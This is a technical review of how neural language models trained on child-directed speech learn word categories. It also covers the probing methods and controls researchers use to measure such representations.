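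Within the nouns, the categories formed larger groups, including foods, living things and man-made objects. Body parts were closest to clothing, perhaps because adults mostly mention a child's arms and feet while dressing the child. In the family category, *mother* was closer to *father* than to its synonym *ma*. *Mother* and *ma* occur in different kinds of talk, while *mother* and *father* are followed by similar words.

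### Same kind or same situation

Skip-gram and the LSTMs had almost the same balanced accuracy, but they differed in which words they placed closest together. The SRN's neighbours, which resemble the LSTM's, show the contrast:

| Word | Closest words in the SRN | Closest words in Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|
| *dog* | squirrel, fox, horse, tiger, wolf | pup, collie, kitten, woggy, bark |
| *bed* | crib, room, desk, pouch, house | sleep, crib, blanket, bedroom, nap |
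| *fish* | whale, hay, goldfish, goose, turkey | angler, turtle, glub, swim, fins |
| *snow* | treasure, log, motorcycle, taxi, mail | man, flake, white, Baum, melt |

The recurrent networks tend to group words by taxonomic relations, while Skip-gram tends to group them by thematic ones. Huebner and Willits attribute this to word order. A recurrent network has to predict the next word, and the words that can follow *dog* differ from those that can follow *bark*. They trained Skip-gram to predict up to three words on either side, without information about those words' positions. *Dog* and *bark* occur in the same conversations and share many neighbours, so their Skip-gram vectors can be close even though one is a noun and the other usually a verb.

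This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of word order, because skip-gram also used words on both sides of the target word, lacked a recurrent layer and went through the corpus differently. The row for *snow* includes *treasure*, *motorcycle* and *taxi*, which are neither the same kind of thing as snow nor part of the same scene. Huebner and Willits found no pattern among them except that all are nouns. The network's tendency to group words by kind is therefore partly a tendency to group them by part of speech, which looks like knowledge of kinds only where the network has also learned finer distinctions.

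They find this tendency interesting because children tend to assume that a new noun names a kind of thing rather than a set of things found together. But they had no data on how children would do on the same category task, and they warn that a higher score makes the LSTM a better machine-learning model but not necessarily a better model of a child.

### Learning from the speech one child hears

CHILDES combines speech to many children, and no child hears all of it. Wang, Vong and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Structure in One Child's Linguistic Experience*, used recordings from a camera worn by a single child between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The transcripts provided 225,001 training tokens, including punctuation, which they estimate is 0.5% to 4% of what a child hears in two years. They used these tokens to train an LSTM and a simpler model, CBOW, which predicts a missing word from its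 neighbours.

They examined each model's word embeddings instead of its hidden states. This avoids Plate's problem, because a word's embedding is static and doesn't change with the words that come before it at test. The embeddings started out random, but after training, nouns were separated from verbs, and transitive verbs from intransitive ones. The six most frequent unambiguous nouns from each of eight categories also formed visible clusters for categories including animals and clothing.

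*Milk*, *farm* and *cow* formed a thematic cluster, which Wang and colleagues traced to a picture book about a farm that a parent had read to the child. With so little data, a single book can affect how the model groups some words.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the models use the noun-verb distinction when they predict, which a cluster in a plot does not prove. They removed a noun or verb from 2,412 places in unseen utterances and had the models score every noun and verb in the vocabulary as a replacement. The LSTM favoured the correct part of speech in 97.96% of cases and CBOW in 91.20%, against 65% for always choosing a verb. They ran no similar test for semantic categories, so the evidence that the models used those is weaker.

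The finding also held for other children and other models. In *A systematic investigation of learnability from single child linguistic input* (2024), Qin, Wang and Lake trained six models on speech to each of three children, with 212,000 to 240,000 tokens per child. Two were LSTMs and four were transformers, including two that learned to fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. For comparison, they also trained the models on a similar amount of Wikipedia text and on a CHILDES corpus of 8.2 million tokens. Nouns and verbs separated in every case, and clusters such as body parts, clothing and animals appeared again.

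The larger CHILDES corpus and the Wikipedia sample gave more distinct grammatical clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to the larger vocabularies of these datasets. Because they plot the clusters but don't score them, it is hard to tell how much weaker the semantic categories are when they are learned from one child's input rather than from five million words. Transformers formed similar groups, so recurrence is evidently not required.

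### A mathematical account

Recent theory explains why broad categories should dominate and why they should appear first. It begins with a table of which words ever follow which contexts. In this invented corpus, a 1 means that the word in that row follows the phrase at least once:

| Next word | *the dog* | *the wolf* | *the apple* | *the pear* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ran* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *slept* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
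| *barked* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *howled* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *ripened* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *rotted* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *pie* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *tart* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The zeros matter because softmax never gives a word a probability of exactly zero. If *barked* never follows *the wolf*, training can always reduce the loss a little more by lowering its score, and the vectors grow without limit. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, proved that the direction in which they grow depends only on the pattern of ones and zeros, not on how often each word follows. Two contexts with exactly the same set of next words end up pointing in the same direction:

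$$\cos(h_j, h_{j'}) \to 1$$

The frequencies still affect one part of the vectors, but that part stays finite as the vectors grow, so its share of the whole keeps shrinking. In the earlier example with *spoon*, all three words could follow every noun, so the states settled at finite values that depended on the frequencies.

Zhao and colleagues also described the geometry for contexts that share only some of their next words. Call the table $B$, and subtract each column's mean to get $\tilde{B}$. The singular value decomposition,

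$$\tilde{B} = U \Sigma V^\top$$

writes the table as a sum of patterns, each pairing a set of next words with a set of contexts. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each pattern, called its singular value. After long training, the output weights and the hidden states approach the directions of

$$W_y \sim U\Sigma^{1/2}R \qquad H \sim R^\top\Sigma^{1/2}V^\top$$

where the columns of $H$ are the hidden states for the different contexts and $R$ is a rotation that leaves their similarities unchanged.

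*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) treats these patterns as the concepts a network learns and studies the order in which it learns them. In the example, the strongest pattern has a singular value of 2.24. It gives the two animals one sign and the two fruits the other, and pairs the animals mainly with *ran* and *slept*. Two patterns with a value of 1 separate *dog* from *wolf* and *apple* from *pear*. The last, at 0.71, treats all four contexts alike. Together, the patterns give a cosine of .19 between the states for *the dog* and *the wolf*, and −.31 between those for *the dog* and *the apple*. Although no one supplied the categories, the animal–fruit pattern is strongest because more next words distinguish animals from fruits than distinguish one animal from another.

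The singular values also determine the order of learning. With small starting weights and a small learning rate, pattern $k$ emerges rather suddenly at a time proportional to $1/\sigma_k$, so the split between animals and fruits would appear in less than half the time needed to separate *dog* from *wolf*. Zhao and Thrampoulidis observed this order in a small transformer trained on sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…". The transformer distinguished animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data and learned finer properties between the 40th and the 200th.

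Several assumptions lie behind these results:

- The network can give each context any hidden state, whatever its architecture.
- The hidden state has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words.
- Training continues until the loss is practically at its minimum.
- $\tilde{B}$ is a good stand-in for the matrix that the proof actually yields. Proofs of this cover only symmetric cases, though experiments support it more widely.
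- For the order of learning, the loss is the squared error instead of cross-entropy.

Huebner and Willits's networks do not meet the second condition, because they have 512 units for 4,096 words. A recurrent network's states also cannot vary freely, because the network computes each one from the one before. The theory therefore shows that prediction *can* produce categories without any other source of information, but we cannot use it to calculate the balanced accuracy to expect from an SRN.

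Patterns in real text are also harder to interpret than those in the table. In simplified versions of two text collections, Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that single patterns rarely had a clear meaning. Combining the signs of the five to seven strongest patterns, however, produced recognisable groups of words, such as past-tense verbs, proper names and months. Most of these groups were grammatical, as with the first components of the SRN.

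A long context may occur only once. It then has only one next word, and it shares its whole column only with contexts followed only by that word. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) examines this case in artificial data with a known semantic structure. It describes a semantic geometry that forms during training and then gives way to an arrangement based only on the next word. If this also happens with natural text, longer training would not necessarily produce better categories.

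Word frequency sets another limit. The statistician Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, proved that the distance between two words' output weights reflects how much their contexts differ, up to an error of

$$\sqrt{\epsilon / p}$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures how far the predictions are from the true probabilities on average, and $p$ is the frequency of the rarer word. The distances in the bound run from 0 to 1, so the bound is uninformative when its error term is 1 or more. *Helicopter* is about one word in 30,000 in Huebner and Willits's corpus, so $\epsilon$ must be below about 0.00003 for the guarantee to apply to it. The model may still place rare words correctly, but this theorem does not ensure it. In a simulation with 16 semantic groups, which the model never received as input, the distances between groups had a rank correlation of .79 with the differences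 between their contexts.

Other work starts from how often words occur near each other, regardless of order. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, assume that words closer together in WordNet, a hierarchical database of concepts, co-occur more often. They prove that the main directions of the word vectors then separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, before finer ones. They found this pattern in word2vec, the model family that includes Skip-gram, and in the output weights of the language model Gemma 2B. A method that ignores word order can therefore recover a taxonomy, which fits with Skip-gram's high category score despite its thematic neighbours.

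Two words can be grouped together without occurring together. The months, for example, form a circle in both word vectors and large language models. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that the circle persisted in word vectors even after they removed every sentence that contained two months. They argue that many other words also vary with the season, so each month's place can be recovered from them. Similarly, *dog* and *tiger* can become neighbours in an SRN although adults hardly ever mention them together.

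The architecture still matters, because two networks can predict equally well but organise the same information differently. In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), transformers and recurrent networks learned to predict walks on a grid. Both can reach the best possible loss, but the transformers first extracted the walker's position relative to its target and the time remaining, then computed the prediction from these. The recurrent networks had no separate extraction stage.

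### Categories without the things they name

A common objection is that these categories do not amount to meaning. The network that groups *dog* with *wolf* has received only text, so it cannot connect the group to anything outside that text. Elman accepted the point in 1990, writing that "the content of the categories is not known to the network". He suggested that a more realistic model would have to learn word meanings by associating utterances with their surroundings.

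Huebner and Willits concede that it may not be appropriate to call the learning "semantic" in models that receive only text. But they regard this as a matter of terminology rather than a fundamental limit on the learning method, because the distributional principle also works on other kinds of data. They cite Sadeghi, McClelland and Hoffman, who applied it to objects in pictures in 2015. Cats and dogs appear in similar visual surroundings, which differ from those of forks and spoons, and the model recovered the similarities between objects.

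Wang and colleagues gave a second LSTM a video frame of what the child saw with each utterance. The images improved its predictions somewhat, especially for nouns and verbs, lowering perplexity from 24.80 to 22.10. They hardly changed the similarities between word vectors, which correlated at .82 with those of the text-only LSTM.

Seeing may still add much to meaning, because the frames matched the utterances only loosely and the network, which was still trained to predict the next word, did not need to identify the object that a word named. The objection is right about what these networks lack, but it does not refute the narrower claim that a learner could find many human categories from the order of words alone. The comparison with images suggests that most of the structure useful for predicting the text was in the text itself.

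## Trained classifiers and the controls they need

Balanced accuracy gives every hidden unit the same weight, so a few dominant units can hide a category difference in the other units. A classifier trained on the frozen network's states for words of known category can learn to ignore the dominant units, but a high score may reflect the classifier's learning more than the network's.

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) called this method *diagnostic classifiers* in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*. Their recurrent networks had learned to work out arithmetic expressions one symbol at a time. For each hypothesis about how the networks did this, Hupkes et al. derived what the hidden state should contain at each step, then trained a classifier to predict it from the actual states.

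The simplest version is linear:

$$\hat{c} = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Here $h$ is a hidden state, $\hat{c}$ the predicted probability of each category, $A$ a matrix with one row per category, and $b$ a list of offsets. For 29 categories and 512 hidden units, the classifier has 14,877 adjustable numbers.

Such a classifier can easily tell apart the vectors (0.9, −0.9, 0.2, −0.2) and (0.9, −0.9, −0.2, 0.2), even though they correlate at .91. A row of weights (0, 0, 1, −1) gives the first a score of 0.4 and the second a score of −0.4.

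The same flexibility makes accuracy on the training words useless as evidence. Unless the vectors are arranged in some special way, a linear boundary in 512 dimensions can separate 720 vectors under almost any two-way labelling, including a random one. Only accuracy on new data is informative, and how informative it is depends on what counts as new.

### Splitting by word

Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns 80% of all word occurrences to the classifier's training set. Of the 175 hidden states for *helicopter*, about 140 go into the training set and about 35 into the test set. The classifier can then label the test states correctly by identifying the word *helicopter* and applying the label it learned for that word.

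High accuracy on new occurrences of the training words can be misleading. One-hot vectors are all equally far apart, yet a linear classifier can reach 100% on such a test, because its weight matrix $A$ has a separate column for each word and training can store the word's category there. For a word outside the training set, the column keeps its starting values, so the prediction is no better than a guess. The experimenter therefore has to put all occurrences of a word in either the training set or the test set.

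*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) measured memorization by comparing a classifier's accuracy on matched sets of words that had and had not occurred in its training sentences. The classifier predicted parts of speech from the vectors of a Czech-to-English translation model. With static vectors and 50 training sentences, a linear classifier scored 98.5% on the words that had occurred in training and 74.3% on the others. With 30,000 sentences, the gap was still 5.4 points. For contextual vectors, the linear classifier's gap fell from 3.3 points to zero, but a classifier with a hidden layer still had a gap of 1.6 points.

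Contextual vectors thus make memorising harder, though how much harder depends on where they come from. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that linear classifiers identify the current word most easily from a language model's earliest layers and least easily from those around the middle. An SRN's only hidden layer receives the word directly, so it is probably more like the earliest layers.

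Running text is hard to split cleanly into training and test words, because different sentences share most of their words. Probe words make this easier, since the experimenter labels only chosen nouns. Small categories are still a problem, because training on half of a six-word category leaves only three words to learn from. The result then depends on which three are used, so the experimenter should average over many splits.

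### Semantic classes of unseen words

In *Probing for Semantic Classes*, Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019) ran a large test of this kind on static vectors. They used Wikipedia links to assign words to 34 classes, such as food, organisation and living thing, then trained on 44,250 words and tested on 44,250 others. A word can belong to several classes, as *apple* is both a food and an organisation, so they fitted a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class. They scored the results with F1, which is high only if the classifiers find most members of a class and wrongly include few other words.

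| Vectors (400 dimensions) | Linear classifier | Classifier with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | .747 | .786 |
| Skip-gram with word order | .762 | .790 |

Guessing by class frequency scored .273. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues concluded from the difference between the columns that linear classifiers are not enough for semantic classes. Huebner and Willits claim that word order accounts for the contrast between their recurrent networks and Skip-gram, and the difference between the rows bears on that claim. The two methods here are much more alike, and order improves the linear score by only 1.5 points, so it seems to help only a little, at least for classes this broad.

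Splitting by word stops the classifier from memorising the test words, but it can still use the words around them. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (Zhao, Dufter and colleagues, 2020) applied the same 34 classes to BERT, a transformer trained to fill in masked words, and reached an F1 of almost .85 on occurrences of unseen words. As a control, the study gave every word a random vector and represented each occurrence by the average of the random vectors in its sentence. Classifiers using these averages did surprisingly well, although averages of trained vectors did better and BERT's upper layers did better still. A classifier can learn that sentences containing *ate* tend to mention food, and apply this to a food word that was not in its training data. Category information can therefore reach a held-out word's state from its context, as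 it can in an untrained recurrent network.

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined the output weights of Pythia, a family of transformer language models. These weights contain one fixed vector for each vocabulary item. The researchers trained linear classifiers for 35 broad WordNet categories on two-thirds of the vectors and computed balanced accuracy on the rest. They used three controls to check whether word frequency, length and similar properties could explain the result. They predicted the categories from those properties alone, tested random sets of words with matching properties, and shuffled the labels among similar words. The categories became readable very early, between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, which is consistent with networks learning broad distinctions first.

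### Random labels

The best-known control for memorising comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept in every sentence, and called predicting these labels a *control task*. A classifier can learn the labels only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones.

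They tested it on ELMo, a language model with two layers of LSTMs that read in both directions, and on LSTM layers with random weights on top of ELMo's trained word vectors.

| States | Classifier | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
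| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained LSTM | linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

On real labels, all five score within a percentage point of each other, and the untrained LSTM is only 0.3 points behind ELMo's second layer, but their selectivity differs clearly. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that the untrained LSTM leaves word identity easy to read, so the classifier can rely on it, whereas the classifier on layer 2 has to use something that ELMo learned.

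Researchers still use random labels as a control. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) includes a random label for each word, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property. The survey's reading is too generous, because accuracy on random labels depends not only on the classifier but also on how easily it can identify a word from its state. Hewitt and Liang's linear classifier scored 65.2% on random labels with one set of states and 75.7% with another.

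*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompting method that scored 74% on random labels. Under this assumption, it would be the least selective method in the comparison, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite.

The control task is of little use when a classifier for semantic categories is tested on held-out words. A new word's random label cannot be learned from other words, so the classifier is bound to score at chance. It needs a control for any other shortcut in the data instead. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) describes syntax classifiers that failed to generalise to "Jabberwocky" sentences, where nonsense words replace familiar ones.

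A better example is *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), where classifiers predict whether transplanting a state from a language model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early positions succeed more often, so a classifier could score well just by detecting position. To control for this, the study shuffles the labels among states at the same position. Classifiers scored higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of .28 in one model and .26 in another, on a scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The equivalent for nouns would be to shuffle categories among nouns that follow *the*, *a* and *some* about equally often. If the classifier still did better with the true categories, those preceding words could not explain the difference.

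### Counting bits instead of errors

Accuracy also ignores how much data the classifier needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced it with the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. Their *online code* sends the labels in blocks. The sender transmits the first block without any prediction, then both sides train the same classifier on it and use its predictions to shorten the next block, and so on:

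$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(\text{labels } t_i{+}1 \text{ to } t_{i+1} \mid \text{their states})$$

There are $K$ possible labels, $t_i$ is the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$, and $p_i$ is the classifier trained on those $t_i$ labels. Sending a label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives that label.

Suppose eight nouns each name either an animal or a fruit. Without prediction, encoding their labels takes one bit each, or eight bits in total. Now suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of .8 after training on two nouns, and .95 after four. The first two labels take 2 bits, the next two 0.64 and the last four 0.30, for a total of 2.94 bits. If the states are less well organised, so that the classifier is still guessing after two nouns and reaches .8 after four, the total is 5.29 bits. Both classifiers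 might label all of the last four nouns correctly, but the second needs more examples to learn the categories from its states.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment using code length. On ELMo's input vectors, a classifier with two hidden layers was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), because a word's random label is fixed while its real part of speech can change with context. Code length was shorter for the real labels (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302 kilobits). Across ten classifier settings on these vectors, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight, while code length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

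They also compared trained and untrained layers on another set of part-of-speech data. Accuracy was similar, at 97.8% for ELMo's first layer and 95.7% for an untrained one, but the codes were 192 and 294 kilobits long. With the input vectors alone, the code was 462 kilobits long. So random weights could account for 168 of the 270 kilobits that the trained layer saved, merely by mixing in the neighbouring words. The share may well differ for semantic categories.

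### Everything is already in the input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. If a classifier is supposed to measure how much information a state contains about a label, the natural quantity is their mutual information, the amount by which the state reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(C; h) = H(C) - H(C \mid h)$$

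$H(C)$ is the uncertainty about category $C$ beforehand, and $H(C \mid h)$ is what remains once the state is known. The network computes $h_t$ from the words $w_1, \dots, w_t$ and nothing else. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, computation can lose information about a label but cannot add any:

$$I(C; h_t) \le I(C; w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

If different inputs always produce different states, one could in principle recover the words from the state, and the two sides are equal. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a mild assumption for real-valued vectors.

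Huebner and Willits assign each probe word to only one category, so the one-hot vector for *dog* already contains all the information about its category. A trained network's states cannot contain more, and an untrained network's states contain just as much if each word has a distinct state. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect classifier, but nothing about the representation.

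They also reject the preference for simple classifiers. A classifier's errors make the estimate of mutual information too low, so the best classifier gives the best estimate. They question penalising memorisation, since it is a large part of how people learn words; a child, for example, has to be told that a whale is a mammal.

The argument is correct about mutual information, but the results of Pimentel and colleagues show why mutual information is not the quantity of interest. For English parts of speech, BERT's vectors reduced the uncertainty from 3.61 bits to 0.23, and static fastText vectors reduced it to 0.39. In Basque, however, BERT left more uncertainty than fastText, 0.36 bits against 0.29, which the theorem rules out for the true values. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the classifier from limited data. They accept that researchers may care about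 ease of extraction instead, and ask for a proper definition of it, for which description length is one candidate.

Linear classifiers are also useful for studying an SRN because the output layer and the next hidden state both begin with a linear map of $h_t$, so linearly encoded category information is available to the rest of the network in a single step. Testing on held-out words is stricter. A boundary learned from *dog*, *wolf* and *horse* will put *tiger* on the correct side only if the hidden states for these words already share some structure. One-hot vectors fail this test completely, even though they contain all the information needed to identify each word.

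### Present but unused

Even information that is easy to extract may play no part in the network's predictions. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing a property from BERT's final vectors and measuring how much worse BERT became at predicting words. They trained a linear classifier for the property and deleted the directions it used. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, the deletion is

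$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

They then trained a new classifier on what was left, deleted its directions too, and continued until no linear classifier did better than always choosing the commonest label. Deleting directions does damage whatever they contain, so they also deleted the same number of random ones. These are the results for masked words:

| Property | Commonest label | Classifier accuracy | Word prediction before | Property removed | Random directions removed |
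|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 31.8% | 84.4% | 57.0% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Type of named entity | 86.1% | 90.7% | 57.7% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.5% | 57.7% | 56.9% | 57.5% |

The classifier for phrase starts was 26 points more accurate than always guessing the most common label, but removing the property lowered BERT's prediction accuracy by less than one point. The classifier for named entities, such as people and places, beat this baseline by less than 5 points, yet removing that property lowered BERT's accuracy by more than 9. In a second version that left the words unmasked, the rank correlation between classifier accuracy and importance was only .085 across six properties. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest, but a classifier's accuracy at the last layer is evidently a poor indicator of which properties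 BERT's predictions depend on.

Many later studies deleted only one direction, which is not enough. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives a two-unit example in which the state is $(y, y)$, the same quantity stored twice. If the classifier uses the first unit, deleting that unit makes it fail, but a new classifier can recover $y$ from the second. Jiang found the same problem in models that included LSTMs and transformers trained on formal languages. After one direction was deleted, newly trained classifiers were within .02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. Repeated deletion removed the information in most cases, and it reduced two pretrained models' task accuracy by 71% and 89%, while random deletions of the same size reduced it by less than 3%.

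The opposite mismatch also occurs, when a hidden state contains information that the network cannot yet express in its output. He and colleagues took the hidden state that Pythia produced after *The keys to the cabinet* early in training. The model gave *is* a higher probability than *are* with the output weights from that point in training, but the order reversed when they applied the final output weights to the same state.

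For semantic categories in an SRN, the corresponding experiment would delete the directions that separate mammals, fruit and the other categories, then measure how much worse the network predicts the word after a noun. The probe words are all nouns, but if the classifier were trained on nouns and verbs together, deleting the directions it finds could easily remove information about part of speech as well as category.

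### Information in layers

All of these deletions are linear, and so are most of the classifiers. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that such methods miss. Csordás and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which have gates like an LSTM but no separate memory cell, to read up to nine symbols and repeat them. Networks with only 48 or 64 hidden units repeated 95% and 97% of sequences without error, respectively, so their final state must have contained the symbols and their order. But when the researchers looked for a separate set of directions for each position and edited them to change a symbol, the edit worked in about 0% of cases.

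The small networks stored every position in the same directions, at different sizes. Imagine a single unit that adds 1 if the first symbol is *a* and 0.1 if the second symbol is *a*:

| Sequence | Value of the unit | Second symbol |
|---|---|---|
| *b b* | 0 | *b* |
| *b a* | 0.1 | *a* |
| *a b* | 1 | *b* |
| *a a* | 1.1 | *a* |

As the value rises, the second symbol alternates, so no threshold can separate *a* from *b*. It can still be recovered easily in two steps. If the value is above 0.5, the first symbol was *a*. Subtracting 1 then leaves a remainder, and if that is above 0.05, the second symbol was also *a*. The GRU repeats the sequence in much the same way. It outputs the largest symbol, receives it back as input and removes it from the state. Csordás and colleagues call these *onion representations*. Edits that took the layers into account succeeded in 83% and 87% of cases. Linear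 classifiers and classifiers with hidden layers both failed to decode the whole sequence at once from the 64-unit networks.

Linear edits worked more reliably in larger networks, succeeding 91% of the time with 512 units and every time with 1,024. Huebner and Willits's networks also have 512 units, but they have to distinguish 4,096 words instead of 30 symbols, so their size doesn't guarantee that linear edits would work.

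This problem probably doesn't affect the category of the word just read, since that word enters the state at full strength, but it is more likely to affect earlier words. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), linear classifiers recovered the number at each position of a short sequence almost perfectly from the final state of simple recurrent networks, but did worse at some positions for GRUs and LSTMs. An LSTM's state may therefore still contain an earlier word that a linear classifier cannot recover.

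## The same words with ordered, shuffled and no context

When a network reads a noun in a real sentence, the category information in its hidden state can come from the noun, the words before it, or both. In *Order matters*, Huebner and Willits tried to separate these sources by changing the input at test. They tested the same trained SRNs on 563 nouns from 29 categories, presenting each noun after its normal context, after the same context words in random order, and alone.

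The comparison was part of a study of training order. Elman reported in 1993 that a network learned an artificial grammar better if it started with simple input, but Rohde and Plaut found in 1999 that starting simple hurt more often than it helped. Huebner and Willits tested whether starting simple helps with natural language, using adults' speech to children because it grows more complex as the children get older.

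### Ten networks and three tests

The corpus contained 5.1 million words from 3,251 transcripts of speech to American children up to age six. Full stops and question marks counted as words. Speech to the youngest children had shorter utterances, a larger share of nouns and fewer new word sequences than speech to older children.

Huebner and Willits trained five SRNs on the corpus in age order and five on the same blocks in random order. Each network had 512 sigmoid hidden units and read seven consecutive words to predict the eighth. It went through each block 20 times before moving to the next. They tested every network once before training, four times during training and once at the end.

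Let $F(w_1, \dots, w_n)$ be the hidden state of a network that has started from the state $h_0$ and read these $n$ words. A probe word $w$ occurs $N_w$ times in the corpus, and $c_{i,1}$ to $c_{i,6}$ are the six words before its $i$-th occurrence. The vectors for $w$ in the three tests are

$$v_w^{\text{ordered}} = \frac{1}{N_w}\sum_{i=1}^{N_w} F(c_{i,1}, c_{i,2}, \dots, c_{i,6}, w)$$

$$v_w^{\text{shuffled}} = \frac{1}{N_w}\sum_{i=1}^{N_w} F(c_{i,\pi_i(1)}, c_{i,\pi_i(2)}, \dots, c_{i,\pi_i(6)}, w)$$

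$$v_w^{\text{none}} = F(w)$$

where $\pi_i$ is a random reordering of the positions 1 to 6. Suppose a transcript contains *did you see it? the dog*. The inputs for this occurrence of *dog* could then be:

| Test | Input |
|---|---|
| Ordered context | *did you see it ? the dog* |
| Shuffled context | *? the see did it you dog* |
| No context | *dog* |

Each test gives 563 vectors. Huebner and Willits compared these pair by pair and calculated a balanced accuracy from the comparisons, using the best threshold for each test.

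### A word alone is its input weights

For a word without context, the SRN equation has a single step:

$$F(w) = f(W_x e_w + W_h h_0 + b)$$

If the starting state is zero, the recurrent term disappears:

$$F(w) = f(W_x e_w + b)$$

The hidden state for a word with no context is therefore its column of input weights plus an offset that is the same for every word, passed through the squashing function. Changing the starting state $h_0$ changes only the offset. For example, when $h_0$ is set to Elman's value of 0.5, the network adds $W_h h_0$ to every word's column.

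Squashing makes little difference to the Pearson correlation if the weights are small. Near zero the sigmoid is almost a straight line, $\sigma(z) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{z}{4}$, so it turns the column (0.4, −0.2, 0.1) into (0.60, 0.45, 0.52). This change of scale and level doesn't affect the correlation. With larger weights, squashing also changes the relative spacing of the values. In (4, −2, 1) the third value is halfway between the other two, but squashing gives (0.98, 0.12, 0.73), where it is much closer to the first.

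A large offset would make all words look more alike. In *Structured Semantic Knowledge*, Huebner and Willits describe an offset at the output layer only. If they built the networks for *Order matters* in the same way, $b$ is zero, and the no-context test comes close to comparing the input weights directly.

Huebner and Willits (2021) made the direct comparison three years later in *Scaffolded input promotes atomic organization in the recurrent neural network language model*, using the input weights as word vectors without any squashing. Ten SRNs trained on a similar corpus scored about 66%. This is close to the score for lone words after random-order training in the 2018 experiment, though the probe words, vocabulary and amount of training differed.

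### The scores

| Test | Age-ordered training | Random-order training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered context | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| Shuffled context | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| No context | 68.1% | 65.2% |

For ordered and shuffled context, Huebner and Willits report one figure for both kinds of training because they found no difference between the two at the end of training. The score rose gradually with training in all three tests.

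An untrained network should score about 50% on this test, so the lone-word scores of 68.1% and 65.2% show that training stored category information in the nouns' own weights.

The other scores suggest a simple way to divide the benefit of context between the presence of the words and their order. Putting the context words in their original order adds 5.0 points (73.2 − 68.2). Including them in any order adds 0.1 points after age-ordered training (68.2 − 68.1) and 3.0 points after random-order training (68.2 − 65.2). On this reading, the age-ordered networks gain almost nothing from context unless its words are in order.

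Roughly, Huebner and Willits take the score with ordered context to measure how well the network derives meaning from context, and the score with shuffled context to measure how well it does so without information about word order. They take the score without context to measure abstract knowledge of the word. But the three inputs also differ in other ways.

### One state against an average of many

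The vectors for ordered and shuffled context are averages over every occurrence of the noun, at least ten and often many more. The no-context vector is a single state, so it differs from the other two both in lacking context and in not being an average.

Averaging a noun's hidden states across sentences smooths out what is peculiar to each sentence. If these deviations are independent, they shrink to about 32% of their original size with ten occurrences and to 7% with 200. The average keeps whatever the noun's contexts have in common, which can carry category information even in an untrained network.

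A noun presented alone has no sentence-specific deviations to smooth out, but it also lacks information from the contexts it usually appears in. The 73.2% for ordered context therefore does not measure how well the network would do with one sentence per noun. Huebner and Willits compare the benefit of context to the word superiority effect, in which people recognise letters better inside a word than alone. In those experiments, people see one word at a time, whereas the network's vector for *dog* pools every sentence in the corpus that contains *dog*.

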